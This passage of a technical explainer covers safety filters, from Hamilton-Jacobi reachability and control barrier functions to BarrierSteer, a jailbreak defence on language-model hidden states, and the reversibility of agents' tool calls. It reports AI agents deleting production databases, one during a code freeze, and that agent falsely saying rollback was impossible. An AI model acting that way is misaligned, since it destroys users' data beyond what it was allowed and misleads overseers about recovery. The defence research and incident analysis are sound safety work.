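{ x : for every u(·) there are a d(·) and a time τ in [t, T] such that x(τ) ∈ F }

*Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2026) gives the same definition. A backward reachable *set*, by contrast, covers only failures at the final moment. Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues (2025) draw this distinction in *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)*.

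The order of the quantifiers matters. The disturbance comes after the control, so it may depend on it. If a car can pass a pedestrian only on the left or on the right, and the pedestrian can step either way after the car has begun to swerve, the car may be doomed. If the pedestrian had to commit first, the driver could choose the other side. Changing "every control" to "some control" has a larger effect, because the set then contains every state from which failure is possible. For the car at 20 m/s, with full braking available unless the table says otherwise, the boundaries are:

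| States in the set | Condition | Distance from the wall |
|---|---|---|
| Some control fails | ∃u ∃τ | Any distance, given enough time |
| Every control fails | ∀u ∃τ | Under 25 m |
| Every control fails if the brakes may lose a quarter of their force | ∀u ∃d ∃τ | Under 33.3 m |
| A driver who reacts after 1.5 seconds fails | ∃τ under this policy | Under 55 m |

Some papers use "backward reachable tube" for the kind of set in the last row. Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024), in *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, define the tube as the states from which one policy reaches the failure set, yet describe reaching the failure set as "unavoidable". Their policy steers a simulated Cessna along a runway at 5 m/s, using a neural network that estimates the aircraft's position from a wing camera. From one starting state in the morning, the network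 mistook a marking at the side of the runway for the centreline, and the aircraft left the runway. At night the marking was too dark to see, and the aircraft taxied successfully from the same state. A safe way to steer therefore existed in the morning too, so the state was not doomed, although the aircraft had passed a policy-relative point of no return.

A doomed state fails under every policy, so the tube for one fixed policy contains all the doomed states and usually others that a better controller could save. States outside the tube are safe under that policy. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) also trains and verifies safe regions for a system under a fixed policy, so a state outside those regions may only need a better controller.

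### The cost of a grid

A grid with 101 points on each axis has about ten thousand points for the car. Bansal and Tomlin used one with 101³ points, about a million, for a chase between two vehicles, described by their relative position and heading. If the state instead contains each vehicle's own position and heading, it has six numbers, and a grid with the same spacing needs about a trillion points, or about 4 terabytes for a single moment. The state of a quadrotor drone has 13 numbers (position, orientation, velocity and rate of rotation), so its grid would need more than 10²⁶ points.

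In 2013, Kaynama and Oishi put the practical limit for grid methods at three or four dimensions. Bansal and Tomlin report that by 2020 it was about five, or seven on a very coarse grid whose numerical errors build up quickly.

One way around the limit is to split the system into parts and compute a kernel for each. Kaynama and Oishi prove that this gives the exact answer for linear systems if the parts do not influence each other and each has its own controls and constraints. They also show what goes wrong when the parts share a control. For example, two quantities might change at rates x₁ + u and x₂ − u, where both quantities must stay between −1 and 1 and u can be anything from −1 to 1. At x₁ = x₂ = 1, u = −1 holds the first quantity in place and u = +1 holds the second, so each part looks safe by itself. But the two rates add up to 2 whatever u is, so at least one quantity is rising and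 leaves its range.

Splitting can also miss dangerous states in traffic. Bansal and Tomlin considered two vehicles trying to escape a third. Checking each pair of vehicles separately missed states from which the pursuer can force the other two to collide. An engineer can avoid such errors by treating whatever the smaller model leaves out as a worst-case disturbance, but the computed safe set is then smaller than the true one.

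### Replacing the grid with a neural network

DeepReach, Bansal and Tomlin's method, stores the value function in a neural network that maps a state and a time to a value. Training doesn't require known correct values, because the program can measure the network's error using the variational inequality. In each round, it draws about 65,000 random states, measures how far the network's values and slopes are from satisfying the inequality, and adjusts the network to reduce the error. Training starts at the end of the horizon, where the value equals the margin, and extends backwards in time.

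Training took 16 hours for the three-dimensional chase and 25 hours for a ten-dimensional problem in which two cars have to pass a stranded vehicle. In the chase, where the right answer is known, the error in the tube's volume was 0.43%. Bansal and Tomlin do not expect the method to overcome the dimension problem in general, but they suggest that the value functions of many robots may have a simpler structure than the number of dimensions implies. They also say that prediction errors are inevitable, which makes safety guarantees difficult.

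If the learned value is too high, a doomed state can pass as safe, whereas a value that is too low only makes the shield intervene too early. DeepReach's training penalises both errors equally. In *ConDR*, Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026) instead train the network towards a value slightly below the true one. They prove that the exact solution of their modified equation never exceeds the true value and falls short of it by at most ε times the remaining time, where ε is a safety margin chosen by the engineer.

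The proof does not cover the trained network, which only approximates that solution. In the six-dimensional chase, the network missed 0.06% of the unsafe states, compared with 1.23% for DeepReach. Givens and colleagues then used each network as a shield, starting runs from states known to be safe. In the three-dimensional chase, collisions with a simple pursuer fell from 4.6% of runs to none. In the six-dimensional chase, the pursuer made the worst-case moves computed from one fixed DeepReach network, and collisions fell only from 9.8% to 7.8%. A correct value function should have prevented all of them.

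An overly pessimistic shield can be worse than none. When Givens and colleagues removed the parts of the training that stop the network from labelling everything unsafe, it missed no unsafe states, but the vehicle it controlled collided in 35% of runs, about twice as often as with no shield. The likely reason is that the shield uses the slope of the value function to choose its evasive action, and the slope was no longer meaningful.

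### Guarantees for a learned value function

Solanki and colleagues obtain a guarantee that holds at every state in a chosen region. A solver searches the whole region, not just a sample, for a point where the network violates the equation by more than a set amount. If it finds one, they train the network further near that point. If it proves that no such point exists, the true value lies within a known distance ε of the learned one. States whose learned value is above ε are certainly safe, and those whose learned value is below −ε are certainly doomed.

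They demonstrated this on a system described by the same two numbers as the car, position and speed, using a network of only 16 neurons. The best bound they could certify was 0.243, after a final check that took an hour and a half. That is a wide band, because the function describing the set in their example goes no lower than −0.5. Larger networks quickly become too complex for the solver. *Certified Approximation of Probabilistic Reachable Sets via Parabolic Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs Equations* (Gim, Yang and Kim, 2026) likewise turns verified error bounds into certified inner and outer limits for systems with random noise. Its complete certification is for a one-dimensional system, while its examples in three, four and ten dimensions show only that a network can produce a good candidate.

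In higher dimensions, researchers settle for a statistical guarantee. *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (2025) calls a state safe only if its computed value is above a threshold δ, which is chosen from test samples and is higher than the usual threshold of zero. With a confidence the user specifies, at most a small share of the states above δ are unsafe. The guarantee covers states drawn at random, so a system that keeps returning to the same part of its safe set, or is steered there by an opponent, may encounter unsafe states far more often.

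Feng and colleagues use this kind of guarantee with a limit of 1%. Their drone had to fly through a gate from a random 13-dimensional starting state. They verified 3.65% of all states as safe, whereas two earlier methods could not verify any region. Their policy succeeded from 4.8% of starting states. They attribute this low rate to gravity, which makes most random starts break a limit on vertical speed whatever the drone does. Two other planning programs did even worse, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it, because there may be a safe policy that none of these methods found.

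The same paper reports results in 80 dimensions, where the network wrongly accepted about 2% of the states it should have rejected. The correct answer was available for comparison because that problem breaks down into simple parts, so the result is weak evidence about an arbitrary 80-dimensional system. In a simulated race, the network received more than 16,000 numbers, but nearly all of them were pixels in an overhead image of the track. A badly tuned driving program crashed in about half of its trials without the shield, but with it had no collisions in 50 trials on tracks used in training or on new ones. A small physical car then drove ten laps of an unfamiliar track without a collision, at up to 1.5 m/s.

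### The discounted safety Bellman equation

Reinforcement learning can estimate the value function from simulated experience, without an explicit formula for f. Over an unlimited horizon, the equation to be solved is

V(x) = min { l(x), max over u of V(x′) }

where x′ is the next state. This equation has many solutions. A constant lower than every margin satisfies it, for example, so a learner could settle on the answer that every state is doomed. In technical terms, the equation is not a contraction, meaning that repeated updates need not shrink an error. Fisac and colleagues addressed this in 2019 with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

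V(x) = (1 − γ) l(x) + γ min { l(x), max over u of V(x′) }

Each round of updates now multiplies the largest error by at most γ, and the equation has only one solution. *λ-Reachability* (2026) applies the equation to humanoid robots and interprets γ as the probability that the run continues. It also notes that the solution approaches the original value as γ approaches 1. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a version with a worst-case disturbance.

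For any γ below 1, however, a doomed state can have a positive value. Suppose a doomed system keeps a margin of 10 until it fails and has a margin of −1 from then on. If the failure is n steps away, the discounted value is 10 − 11γⁿ. With γ = 0.99, this is negative up to nine steps before the failure but positive at ten, so the learner would classify the system as safe ten steps before a certain failure. With γ = 0.999, the value is negative up to 95 steps before the failure, but errors shrink more slowly during training. The discount therefore limits how early a learned value can identify a doomed system.

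*Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) also objects that some earlier discounted methods changed the meaning of the value. It proposes a different equation that is still a contraction but keeps the boundary at V = 0 in the right place. In numerical tests, its results agree closely with standard Hamilton–Jacobi solutions.

### Reachability in a learned latent space

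For some failures, such as a robot spilling a drink, nobody can write down a useful state or a margin function. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) instead starts from camera images and uses a *world model*, a neural network that compresses each image into a list of numbers, the latent state, and predicts how those numbers change after an action. A classifier trained on labelled examples marks the latent states that count as failures. Reinforcement learning then estimates the value function from trajectories that the world model generates. The latent state in the paper's experiments has 544 numbers, far too many to compute the value function exactly.

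*AnySafe* (2025) makes the failure set adjustable after training, so that a user can specify what to avoid by supplying an image of it.

In this setting, a negative value means that the world model predicts failure for every action the learned policy might try. *When World Models Lie* (2026) describes such a system as "doomed to fail despite the best efforts", but this holds for the real robot only if the predictions are right. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) warns that a world model can predict the wrong future in situations its training did not cover, and that a shield relying on those predictions can then miss real failures.

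The compression can also discard information that safety depends on. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) notes that a shield can distinguish only situations that remain different in the latent state, and that a certificate for the latent state does not automatically hold for the real system. At 20 m/s and 40 metres from the wall, the car can still stop on a dry road but not on a wet one that halves its braking. If the world model compresses images of the two roads to the same latent state, the shield has to treat them alike, so it will brake either too early on the dry road or too late on the wet one, however accurately it solves the equation.

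## When can a barrier function replace the full computation?

A shield built on the Hamilton–Jacobi value function V needs V in advance, and computing V exactly is practical only for small systems. To use a *control barrier function* instead, an engineer proposes a function h of the state that is positive inside some region, zero on its boundary and negative outside, and then checks one condition at each state in the region. If the condition holds everywhere in the region, a shield can keep the system inside without anyone having to compute the states from which failure is unavoidable.

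### The condition and the filter

Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, set out the form that most later work uses. In every state of the region, some allowed control u must give

dh/dt ≥ −α h

where α is a positive rate that the engineer chooses. (The general definition allows any increasing function of h that is zero at zero in place of αh.) If α is 1 per second and h is in metres, h may fall by up to 20 metres per second when it is 20, by 1 metre per second when it is 1, and not at all when it is 0. A system that always uses the full allowance has h(t) = h(0)e^(−αt), which shrinks but never reaches zero. On the boundary the condition becomes dh/dt ≥ 0, which is Nagumo's condition for staying in a set.

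Earlier definitions required that h never fall anywhere in the region. A car approaching a wall would then have to brake fully whenever it was moving. The weaker condition lets the system use up its margin, but only more and more slowly.

The shield then solves a small optimisation problem many times a second:

minimise ‖u − u_proposed‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −α h and u within its limits

If the proposed action already meets the condition, the shield leaves it alone. Otherwise, the shield changes the action just enough to meet the condition. When the control enters the equations of motion linearly, finding this smallest change is a *quadratic program*, a type of problem that computers solve fast. Ames and colleagues mention related controllers that solved such programs 200 to 1,000 times a second on a walking robot and on model cars.

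### Two barriers for the car

The car's distance s from the wall is a poor choice for h, even though failure means reaching s = 0 while moving. The distance changes at the rate −v, which does not include the braking b, so braking cannot affect whether the condition holds at a given distance and speed. With α = 1 the condition is s ≥ v. At 20 m/s, the shield therefore allows any action until the car is 20 metres from the wall and none after that, although the point of no return was at 25 metres. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) notes that in such cases even unlimited actuation cannot enforce the condition.

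The distance minus the stopping distance works, because full braking holds it constant. It is the car's value function again:

h = s − v²/16

The barrier condition then requires b ≥ 8(1 − αh/v). At 20 m/s, with α = 1, the shield does nothing until the car is 45 metres from the wall. It requires 2 m/s² of braking at 40 metres, 6 m/s² at 30 metres, and the full 8 m/s² at 25 metres. If the driver is already braking at 3 m/s² at 40 metres, the shield does not intervene. With α = 2, the shield first acts at 35 metres and then brakes harder, but it protects the same region.

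Ames and colleagues use a barrier of this form to keep a car in its lane. A 12-foot lane leaves a 6-foot car about 0.9 metres on each side. Their h is the distance left on the side the car is drifting towards, minus the distance it would still drift while steering back at the maximum permitted sideways acceleration.

### When the brakes cannot deliver what the barrier demands

Unlike many simpler barriers, the stopping-distance barrier takes the brakes' strength into account. Ames and colleagues started from the common rule that a car should follow another at a gap, in metres, of at least 1.8 times its speed in metres per second. With no limit on the force at the wheels, their simulated car always kept this gap, but it accelerated and braked harder than typical comfort limits allow. Adding those limits to the program could have left it without a solution, so they derived new barriers that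 allow for the distance the car needs under limited braking.

The one-second rule for the car and the wall shows both ways such a barrier can go wrong. It sets h = s − v and, with α = 1, requires braking of at least 2v − s. At 20 m/s, the required braking reaches the limit of 8 m/s² when the car is 32 metres from the wall. Between 32 and 25 metres, the program has no solution, although the driver can still stop. *Sufficient Conditions for Feasibility of Optimal Control Problems Using Control Barrier Functions* (2020) describes this conflict between the barrier condition and the braking limit in cruise control. The opposite error is more dangerous. At 22 metres, h is still +2, although the car can no longer stop before the wall. *Prediction-Based Control Barrier Functions for Input-Constrained Safety Critical Systems* (2024) warns of the same error in a cruise-control barrier that stays positive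 when the car is already too fast to slow down in time.

Changing the rate α resolves only some of these conflicts. At 25 metres, raising α to 2.4 reduces the required braking to 8 m/s², but this only postpones the problem. On the boundary h is zero, so α has no effect, and a car at 20 m/s and 20 metres would have to brake at 20 m/s². *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) shows how to find such conflicts before the system runs. The method applies to linear systems with flat-sided safety limits, including cases where several limits act through the same control, such as when one requires more braking and another less. It determines exactly where the program has a solution, finds the smallest rates that make it solvable throughout the region, and identifies cases where no rate works.

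### Leaving the region is not the same as being doomed

A valid barrier can exclude states from which the car can still stop in time. Suppose an engineer assumes braking of only 4 m/s², half of what the car can do, and uses h = s − v²/8. At 20 m/s, the barrier's boundary is then 50 metres from the wall. At 40 metres, h is −10 and the car has left the region that the barrier certifies, but it has not reached a point of no return because it can still stop with 15 metres to spare.

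Enforcing the condition can even bring the car back into the region. With h = −10 and α = 1, the condition requires h to rise by 10 metres per second, which takes 6 m/s² of braking, well within what the brakes can do. If the driver holds that braking, the car re-enters the region after 1.2 seconds. An unsolvable program does not prove that a state is doomed either. At 28 metres from the wall, the condition would require 8.4 m/s², so the program has no solution, yet full braking would stop the car 3 metres short of the wall.

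| Function h | Boundary at 20 m/s | Can the brakes keep the car inside? | State just outside the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| s | 0 m | No | Crashed |
| s − v | 20 m | Only up to 8 m/s | Already doomed since 25 m |
| s − v²/16 | 25 m | Yes | Doomed |
| s − v²/8 | 50 m | Yes | The car can still stop |

Choi and colleagues state that the region of a valid barrier that excludes the failure set always lies inside the viability kernel, and that it is often strictly smaller for hand-designed barriers. If the system model is right, an alarm at h = 0 can therefore sound too early but not too late. This is good enough for a shield, but determining when a failure became unavoidable requires the barrier's boundary to coincide with the edge of the viability kernel, as it does for s − v²/16.

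### Barrier-value functions

Choi and colleagues combine a barrier with the Hamilton–Jacobi computation to get that exact boundary for any system small enough to compute. Without a disturbance, their *control barrier-value function* is

B(x, t) = max over u(·) of [ min over τ from t to T of e^(α(τ−t)) l(x(τ)) ]

where l is the margin, as before. The only difference from V is the exponential factor, which gives later margins more weight. It is always positive, so it cannot change the sign of the result, and B is negative exactly where V is. For the car at 20 m/s and 26 metres, with α = 1 and a horizon of three seconds, V is 1 and B is about 11. At 24 metres both are negative.

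The factor adds a term αB to the variational inequality, so a shield that uses B can let the margin shrink at the rate α, as a barrier does. A shield that required V never to fall would forbid any approach to danger that reduces the margin. In a simulation of a simple system with a position, a speed and a disturbance, the controller became less cautious as α rose from 0 to 0.2 and 0.5, and at 0.5 the system reached its target. The quadratic program also keeps the control within its limits, and it has a solution wherever B is differentiable.

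The finite horizon can also matter. In another simulation, a car with a fixed speed had to steer past obstacles to a goal. A barrier for unlimited time kept the car safe but stopped it from reaching the goal, whereas the barrier-value function only had to keep it safe until it arrived. Barrier-value functions still require the demanding grid computation, so they improve the shield without replacing the full computation.

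### Recurrent barriers

Finding an ordinary barrier can be expensive too. Liu and Mallada note that a common method, which searches for a polynomial h, becomes much slower as the number of dimensions grows. Their *recurrent control barrier function* drops the requirement that the system stay inside the region. It may leave, as long as it can return within a time τ:

for some control, max over t from 0 to τ of e^(αt) h(x(t)) ≥ h(x)

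For example, the car at 12 m/s and 12 metres from the wall has to break the one-second rule before it stops. Under full braking, it satisfies the rule again exactly one second later, at 4 m/s and 4 metres. An ordinary barrier function cannot certify the region where the rule holds, because the car has to leave it, but a recurrent one with τ of one second can accept the manoeuvre.

The relaxation also makes h easier to choose. Liu and Mallada prove that, under some conditions, the distance to the edge of a suitable set is a valid recurrent barrier, so one can search for a set instead of designing a function. Their program divides the state space into cells, simulates sample trajectories from each cell and subdivides the cells it cannot classify. It can process many cells in parallel.

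A system could fail while it is outside the set, even if it can return, so Liu and Mallada also require that the set contain no state from the backward reachable tube for the time τ. This requirement is too weak as they state it. Their tube contains only the states from which every control fails, so a system outside the tube may still fail under the control that returns it to the set. For example, suppose a vehicle can only move forwards, at 1 to 4 m/s, with a thin obstacle half a metre ahead and the set resuming one metre ahead. If τ is 0.3 seconds, the vehicle can avoid a collision for that long by driving slowly, and it can return to the set in that time by driving fast, straight through the obstacle. It meets both requirements, but it will eventually hit the obstacle at any speed it can choose. The argument works if the returning trajectory must also avoid the failure set.

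The one test of the recurrent method involves two aircraft flying at the same speed, one of which can turn to avoid a collision. At all four resolutions, the region that the method marked as unsafe contained the whole unsafe region from the finest Hamilton–Jacobi grid, whereas the coarsest Hamilton–Jacobi grid covered only 51% of that region. At the finest resolution, the recurrent method took 20 seconds and the Hamilton–Jacobi computation took 84, but the recurrent method was slower at the three coarser resolutions. It also marks some safe states as unsafe. A shorter τ reduces this error but takes longer to compute.

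### BarrierSteer

Several researchers have tried to apply barriers to the text that a language model writes. The model produces one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each of its layers computes a *hidden state*, a long list of numbers, for each token. *Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) treats the hidden state at one layer as the state of a system and each new token as a time step. Its method, BarrierSteer, keeps this state in a region that a classifier associates with harmless answers.

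Nobody can write down a formula for that region, so the researchers learn h from examples. They take requests and answers labelled safe or unsafe, record the hidden state at every token of each answer, and train a small neural network to give positive values for safe answers and negative values for unsafe ones. Because each label applies to a whole answer, the harmless opening words of an answer that later turns harmful count as unsafe, and the network may partly learn to predict how the answer will continue.

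As the model writes, BarrierSteer treats the difference between the current hidden state and the previous token's hidden state as a velocity. If h is negative, it makes the smallest change to this velocity that satisfies the barrier condition, and the model continues from the corrected state. BarrierSteer computes the correction with a formula, which takes about 2.4 milliseconds per corrected token. SaP, an earlier method that runs an optimisation each time, takes at least 140 milliseconds.

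Tran and colleagues tested BarrierSteer on four small open models from 2023 and 2024. The training data came from 320 harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard collection, and from nine ways of disguising such requests so that a model will answer them. Another 80 requests were used for testing, and an automatic classifier judged whether the answers were harmful. The tests also included an adaptive attack, which adjusts to the defended model and was not used in training. The table gives percentages without and with BarrierSteer.

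| Model | Nine attacks succeed | Adaptive attack succeeds | Harmless requests refused | Maths problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5 → 0.0 | 70 → 53 | 28.0 → 32.0 | 74.2 → 73.7 |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2 → 0.8 | 74 → 20 | 20.4 → 21.0 | 64.2 → 62.6 |
| Llama-2-7B | 6.1 → 1.3 | 72 → 2 | 41.6 → 43.4 | 20.9 → 20.9 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9 → 0.7 | 62 → 25 | 27.6 → 29.4 | 24.9 → 13.0 |

The defence stops almost all attacks of the kinds used in training, even when the requests are new. Its results against the adaptive attack are much less consistent, and for Gemma they also varied widely between training runs. Tran and colleagues write that the method preserves the models' usefulness. Most of the table fits that claim, but the smallest model lost about half its mathematics score.

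They also trained separate barriers for 14 categories of harm and combined them into one function whose value is close to the smallest of the 14. On Qwen2-1.5B, harmful answers fell from 22.8% to an average of 4.7% with a single barrier and to 0.9% with all 14 combined. When simpler classifiers with flat boundaries replaced the neural networks, the rate of harmful answers with the combined barrier was 2.9%.

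BarrierSteer acts only outside a region, where a larger α requires a faster return, so α sets the strength of the steering. Inside the region, a larger α would give the system more freedom. Raising α from 0.01 to 1 on Qwen2-1.5B cut the adaptive attack's success rate from 25% to 3%, but it also raised the share of harmless requests refused from 29% to 77% and lowered the score on a general-knowledge test from 56% to 38%.

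Tran and colleagues prove that each correction satisfies the barrier condition in a simplified model where the correction can move the hidden state freely for one step. At the default α of 0.01, the condition only requires a violation to shrink by 1% per token, so a violation could take about 69 tokens to halve. The success rates near zero are an experimental result that the theorem is too weak to explain. The theorem also doesn't cover the classifier's mistakes. If h is positive for a hidden state that leads to a harmful answer, the method makes no correction. The paper's guarantee therefore depends on the learned barriers capturing what people mean by safe, and the paper offers no worst-case guarantee for the text.

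### A margin from the toxicity boundary

A state may satisfy a barrier condition while it sits just inside the boundary, where a small error in the classifier or the model is enough to push it out. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, add a required clearance. In their example a toxicity score may not exceed 0.5, and h is 0.5 minus the score. They want h to stay above a margin ε of 0.1 and to recover to 0.3 whenever it falls below that. To enforce this they use a *barrier Lyapunov function*, which grows without limit as h approaches the margin:

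W(h) = log( h / (h − ε) )

W is 0.41 at a clearance of 0.3, 0.69 at 0.2 and 2.4 at 0.11. The filter requires W to fall towards 0.41 at a set exponential rate. At a clearance of 0.2, with the paper's settings, h has to rise by at least 0.115 per unit of time.

The filter acts on the first token but the score depends on the last, so the control affects h only indirectly, as the car's brakes do, and the condition has to involve the rate at which h is already changing. Singh and colleagues prove that the clearance never falls below its starting value or 0.3, whichever is lower. The proof is for an idealised model in which the layers form a continuous flow and the filter acts at every instant with unlimited force. It also requires a smooth toxicity score, a starting state whose clearance is not falling too fast, and a trajectory that stays where the first token can still influence the score. A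 limit on the force could leave the program without a solution, as a limit on braking can for the car.

Their experiment used a toy model with two tokens, each a point on a circle. In 150 trials, neither the new filter nor an ordinary barrier let the score cross the toxicity threshold. The score's median closest approach to the threshold was 0.34 with the new filter and 0.08 with the ordinary barrier. Two trials broke the margin, possibly because the program acts in discrete steps near a point where W changes very fast. The extra clearance took about 56 times as much control effort. When an adversary disturbed the control, the score crossed the threshold in 18% of trials with the new filter and 55% with the ordinary barrier. A disturbance twice as strong raised these figures to 65% and 78%. Singh and colleagues say they make no claims about deployed language models.

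### Barriers on text and barriers on the world

In both methods, h is a score computed from the model's internal numbers while it writes. The car's h is a function of distance and speed, and a collision is defined by the same variables. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) surveys systems that keep the car's arrangement but add a language model. The model sets goals or limits every few seconds or minutes, and a fast conventional controller carries them out behind a safety filter. If the model tells the car to cruise at 30 m/s towards the wall, a filter with h = s − v²/16 still brakes in time. The filter's guarantee depends on the brakes and sensors, and the filter corrects a bad instruction as it would any other unsafe action. Even so, Du and Chan found few formal proofs that such combined systems remain stable.

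An agent that works through software usually has no known equations of motion from which to build such an h, and a barrier function on the agent's text can't replace it. For example, the request that deleted PocketOS's database contained nothing toxic. A classifier could learn to mark such commands as dangerous, but whether the data could be recovered depended on the hosting provider, and an agent's hidden states contain no information about a provider's backups unless the agent has read about them.

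## What decides whether a software agent's action can be undone?

In July 2025, an AI agent deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business. Lemkin had spent nine days building an app on Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs code for its users. SaaStr puts the loss at 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles. Fortune (2025) reported that the project was under a code freeze, so the agent should not have changed anything.

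When Lemkin asked about recovering the data, the agent replied that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed all versions of the database. Lemkin tried a rollback anyway and wrote that "the rollback did work", in a post that LatestLY reproduces. According to The Stack, Replit's documentation already stated that a rollback includes database changes. According to SaaStr, the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on the subject.

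So the data were still recoverable after the deletion, and the agent was wrong to say they weren't. This kind of mistake can make the loss permanent, because somebody who believes the data are gone has no reason to look for a backup before it expires. SaaStr says the false answer nearly prevented the recovery.

### The same loss with different outcomes

Whether an action can be undone depends on the environment as well as the action. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three requirements for restoring an earlier state exactly. There must be a complete record of that state. Whoever wants to undo the action must already have the authority to restore the state without anyone else's help. And no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. Whether the action can be undone also depends on how long the record lasts and whether other people have since made changes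 they want to keep.

Customers of the hosting provider Railway have lost data in several ways that look alike to an outsider. lifeof_jer's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* reports that the call that deleted PocketOS's database also deleted all volume-level backups. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* recounts that Railway's first messages indicated it could not recover anything. Railway then restored the data from its own snapshot, which had existed all along but which PocketOS had no authority to restore.

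Another customer accidentally deleted a schema (a named group of tables in a database) and asked for the same rescue in the forum thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*. The reply called the two cases "very different". Railway keeps snapshots in case somebody deletes a whole volume, which is an event in its own infrastructure, but a command inside the database deleted the schema. A third customer, who had replaced a volume, was told in *Production Data Loss* (muckenhammer-create, 2026) that a deleted volume can be restored within 48 hours but a wiped one cannot. A safety filter can't distinguish these cases if its only information is that "the agent is about to destroy a table".

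### Five classes of action

Waghmare and Sufi sort tool calls into five classes and suggest how much freedom an agent should have with each.

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because no outside state has changed | Act |
| R1, restorable | Writing back the recorded state | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A further action that reaches an acceptable state at a known, limited cost | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
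| R3, hard to recover | A human, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall the effect or make up for it | Never act without authorisation |

The line between R1 and R2 separates restoration from compensation. Restoration returns the system to its earlier state, while compensation takes it to a different state that the people concerned will accept, for instance by cancelling a booking for a fee. Whether compensation avoids a failure depends on the failure set. For example, if an agent emails a client the wrong price, a quick correction can prevent the failure if failure means that the client pays that price, but it probably comes too late if failure means that the client reads it.

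To classify a call, a program looks up the tool in a registry and checks the call's arguments. The call's worst effect determines its class, and unknown tools count as R4. An operator can lower some calls to R1 by saving the old state first, but if the save fails, the original class applies again. The registry covers 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting language models to software. It lists 333 of them as having no effect and puts 115 of the other 203 in R4. These labels are drafts written with the help of AI, so they don't measure how often agents take irreversible actions.

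The labels are unsettled. In a review of 150 tools, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the registry, while 67 were stricter and six were more lenient. The reviewer left the other two tools unrated for lack of evidence. The reviewer, Sufi, is a coauthor of the paper and approved AI-proposed ratings in batches for 139 of the tools. Waghmare and Sufi therefore do not present the result as independent agreement or as an estimate of the registry's accuracy.

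Most of the mismatches are in the middle of the scale. Sufi's rating matched for 58 of the 68 tools labelled R0 or R4, but for only 17 of the 80 rated tools in the three classes between them. Of the 31 tools labelled "restorable", just one kept that label. The disagreements concerned matters such as who could carry out the recovery and whether an outsider might have seen the result, which a tool's name does not settle. (The sample included every R1 and R2 tool, so it overstates disagreement across the registry. Weighting each class by its size gives a match of about 74%.)

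MCP lets tool makers label a tool as read-only, as destructive, or as reaching outside systems. Converting these labels into the five classes gave a different class from the registry's for 118 of 481 tools. The conversion never produces R2, because no label covers compensation.

An agent's earlier actions can also change the class of a call. Fetching a web page normally has no effect, but once an agent has read private data, the address it requests can carry some of that data to an outsider. Waghmare and Sufi's "session guard" therefore moves such calls to R4 after the agent has read data, unless the destination is on an approved list. They applied it to 2,158 recorded runs, some of which contained attacks. They could identify the harmful action in 29 successful attacks, and the guard would have required approval before all 29 actions. A simpler rule based on whether a call reads or writes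 would have required approval before 18. Catching the other 11 requires treating a web request as a possible leak.

The guard would also have required approval 1,904 times in 1,209 harmless runs, compared with 1,895 for the simpler rule. All these figures come from old recordings of one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They don't show what the agent would have done after a refusal, or whether a tired user would have approved the attack anyway.

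### Undoing one change without losing another

In one of the paper's recovery tests, an agent edited a file, a colleague then edited a different paragraph, and someone restored the copy saved before the agent's edit. In all four versions of the test, this restored the original file exactly but erased the colleague's work. A three-way merge, which compares the original, the agent's version and the current version, removed only the agent's edit. When both edits were on the same line, the merge stopped and left the file for a human to resolve.

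The registry labels a Git commit (a saved set of changes in the version-control system that most programmers use) as restorable, because a command called a soft reset undoes it. That worked for ordinary commits but failed unexpectedly in two cases. During an unfinished merge, the reset brought back the files but lost Git's markers for a merge in progress. If a colleague had added a commit after the agent's, resetting by one commit removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place.

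Databases had the same problem in tests with SQLite, a small database program. Dropping a table that the agent had created returned the database to its original state, but it also destroyed any row that somebody else had added to the table in the meantime. A check that compared the database only with its original state would report a perfect recovery. An update to existing data took effect at once, so SQLite's rollback command had nothing to undo. The test program could restore the old values only if it had saved them and nobody had changed the same row since.

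In a browser test, whether an unsaved draft could be recovered after its tab was closed depended on the browser and the type of editor. Reopening the tab restored plain text in the tested versions of Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Text in a rich-text editor, which supports formatting, was lost in all three.

Waghmare and Sufi chose their tests to probe particular claims and ran them on small artificial files and databases, so the results don't show how often recovery works in practice. No test had two writers acting at the same time. Still, a single counterexample is enough to show that a label such as "restorable" needs conditions attached.

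Replit's current backups carry a similar risk. Restoring one replaces the current data, and getting that data back requires help from Replit's data recovery support team. A user who restores yesterday's database to reverse an agent's mistake may lose access to today's orders.

### Beliefs and the world

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, separate what an agent believes from the state of the world. They treat the beliefs as always reversible, because a program can cut the transcript back to an earlier point, but the world can be rolled back only in part. They sort actions into four classes that roughly match R0, R1, R2 and R4, and apply these classes to cases where users change their instructions while the agent is working.

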